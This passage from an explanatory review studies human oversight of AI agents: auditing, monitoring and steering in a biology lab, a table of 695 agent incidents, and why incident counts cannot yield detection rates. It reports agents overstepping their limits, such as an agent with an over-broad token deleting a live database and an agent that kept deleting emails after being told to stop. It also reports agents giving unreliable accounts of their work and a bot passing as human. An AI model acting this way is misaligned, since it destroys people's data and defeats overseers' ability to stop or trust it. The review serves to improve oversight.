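The shares can also understate the scientist's ability to catch errors, because agents may correct errors within seconds, before anyone else can notice them. If the lead agent became quicker at finding errors, the scientist's share would fall even if the scientist's attention and skill stayed the same. Looking only at errors that no agent caught would not solve this. The scientist caught all 15 of those recorded in the third experiment, but this was guaranteed because any error the scientist also missed would be absent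 from the data.

Many of the errors were also minor. In each experiment, between 32% and 41% of corrections required no fix beyond correcting a mistaken statement. The labels seem reasonably reliable. Two models from another company confirmed 84% and 79% of the correction histories, and a human annotator confirmed 18 of a sample of 21. A more serious limitation is that only one scientist took part, so the rise from 12% to 26% could reflect experience with the agents, a different mix of errors or the greater emphasis on data analysis in the third experiment.

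### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh observed scientists testing whether coding agents could do ordinary work in computational biology. In their report, published with the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, they compare three practices. Auditing means examining the agent's actions once it has finished, monitoring means watching while it works, and steering means setting its instructions and limits before it starts.

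The case for auditing comes from an experiment on fruit flies. An agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's results fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of its output. When the scientists reviewed its procedure, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With a less typical fly, the same procedure would have produced a wrong result, and someone who had approved the method because of one correct answer would have had no reason to expect the error.

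Auditing can find errors of this kind, but only after the agent has acted and only if someone has time to work through the record. Relying on the agent's own explanation to save time would be a mistake. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

People monitoring an agent need to recognise problems quickly, so it helps to know what to look at. In another task, an agent had to classify when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. Ryo, the lead researcher, looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, from which an expert can learn more at a glance than from several pages of log. The two legs should alternate, and if they didn't, he would know that something had already gone wrong.

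Some errors would not be visible in the plot. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The legs would still appear to alternate, but each label would describe the wrong moment. A test recording in which a leg lands at a known frame would expose that error better than a closer look at the plot. The example is also limited evidence about live monitoring, because the scientists in this laboratory ran the agents first and examined the results afterwards, rather than watching them continuously.

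Steering can prevent an error. An instruction to average each fly separately would probably have prevented the shortcut, but someone would have had to anticipate it. The scientists debated how detailed their instructions should be. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, while detailed ones made the run more expensive. Writing out every step also takes time that the agent was supposed to save. The laboratory also wanted to find out whether agents could choose an acceptable method, and instructions that supplied the method would have spoiled the test.

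The three practices help at different stages of a failure. Steering makes some failures less likely, monitoring can help people notice a failure sooner, and auditing can show how far it extends. A good audit may be enough for work that is easy to redo, such as a plot. If the agent can send payments or delete data, an audit may show what happened only after it is too late to fix. Passi and Singh argue that users can't manage oversight alone, and that developers and employers have to provide readable records, time for review and the authority to stop an agent. Their observations explain why oversight is difficult, but they come mostly from one laboratory and don't measure how many errors each practice catches.

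### Unnoticed, or noticed too late

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. They separated incidents in which a person took part in each of the AI's contributions, as in a chatbot conversation, from those in which the agent made and carried out decisions by itself. They also classified how the interaction failed, allowing several kinds of failure per incident.

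| Kind of failure | Person involved throughout (453 incidents) | Agent acting by itself (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 114 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to intervene, but this did not restore control | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected could not undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |

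Errors were noticed too late in 22% of the incidents in which the agent acted by itself and in about 1% of the others. Wang and colleagues caution against using such counts to estimate how often failures happen. But the difference makes sense, because a chatbot's wrong answer often does no harm until someone uses it, whereas a file is lost as soon as an agent deletes it.

The clearest example of people having too little time to step in is the loss of a database at the company PocketOS. A coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment. It used an access token that the company had obtained to manage web domains, but the token also gave it control over live systems. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's live database and all the backups stored with it. Even someone who noticed the command at once would have had almost no time to stop it. A token with fewer powers,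 or a backup that the agent couldn't reach, would have helped more than closer supervision.

In another incident, a director of alignment at Meta, whose field is making AI systems behave as people intend, quickly noticed an agent called OpenClaw deleting the emails in her inbox but had no effective way to stop it from her phone. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept deleting them. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program, more than 200 emails were permanently gone.

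Unnoticed errors need a different remedy. An agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, which blocked the people it should have let in. The error was not caught while the software was being built and published, and it went out in more than 170 applications, one of which exposed 18,697 user records. Testing the code with one permitted user and one forbidden user would have revealed the error in time to correct it before publication.

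Sometimes people outside the team discover the problem. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm, rather than anyone responsible for checking the report, found the errors after publication. Earlier, a bot built on the language model GPT-3 answered questions on Reddit for about a week while readers took it for a person. An engineer who was not part of those conversations eventually identified it.

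The databases are a poor source for how long errors took to detect, because incident reports tend to concentrate on the damage. Even a precise duration can measure something other than detection time. When Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline in December 2025, the outage lasted roughly 13 hours, but engineers may have known about the failure for nearly all of that time. The nine seconds at PocketOS is how long the deletion took and doesn't show when anyone noticed it.

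### Why incidents can't give a detection rate

It would be tempting to take the 152 incidents in which nobody noticed the error in time, divide them by 695 and conclude that people miss 22% of agents' errors. But the databases contain only failures that someone eventually discovered and made public. An error that a programmer corrects before lunch rarely makes the news, and an error that nobody ever finds can't. Two organisations with completely different records could therefore look the same from outside, as in this invented example:

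| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by its agents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught before they did harm | 900 | 100 |
| Noticed only after they did harm | 60 | 60 |
| Never noticed | 40 | 840 |
| Reported in public | 30 | 30 |
| Share that someone detected | 96% | 16% |

The 30 public reports would describe the same kinds of late discovery in both cases. More reports wouldn't necessarily mean worse oversight, since Organisation B could double its number of reports by finding failures it used to miss.

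The collection also misses some public incidents. Wang and colleagues selected candidates by product names, tags and words in the titles. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records this search left out, they found 23 that belonged in the study. If the same proportion holds for all the omitted records, they missed about 230 incidents. None of the 23 required a new category, so the omissions have little effect on the list of failure types, but they are another reason not to calculate rates from the counts.

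To estimate a detection rate, someone has to find the failures that users missed. One way is to plant errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. An employer could also choose finished runs at random and have specialists examine them thoroughly. If the specialists found 40 failures in 500 runs, and users had already reported 14 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 35%. The true rate would probably be somewhat lower, because specialists would miss some failures too.
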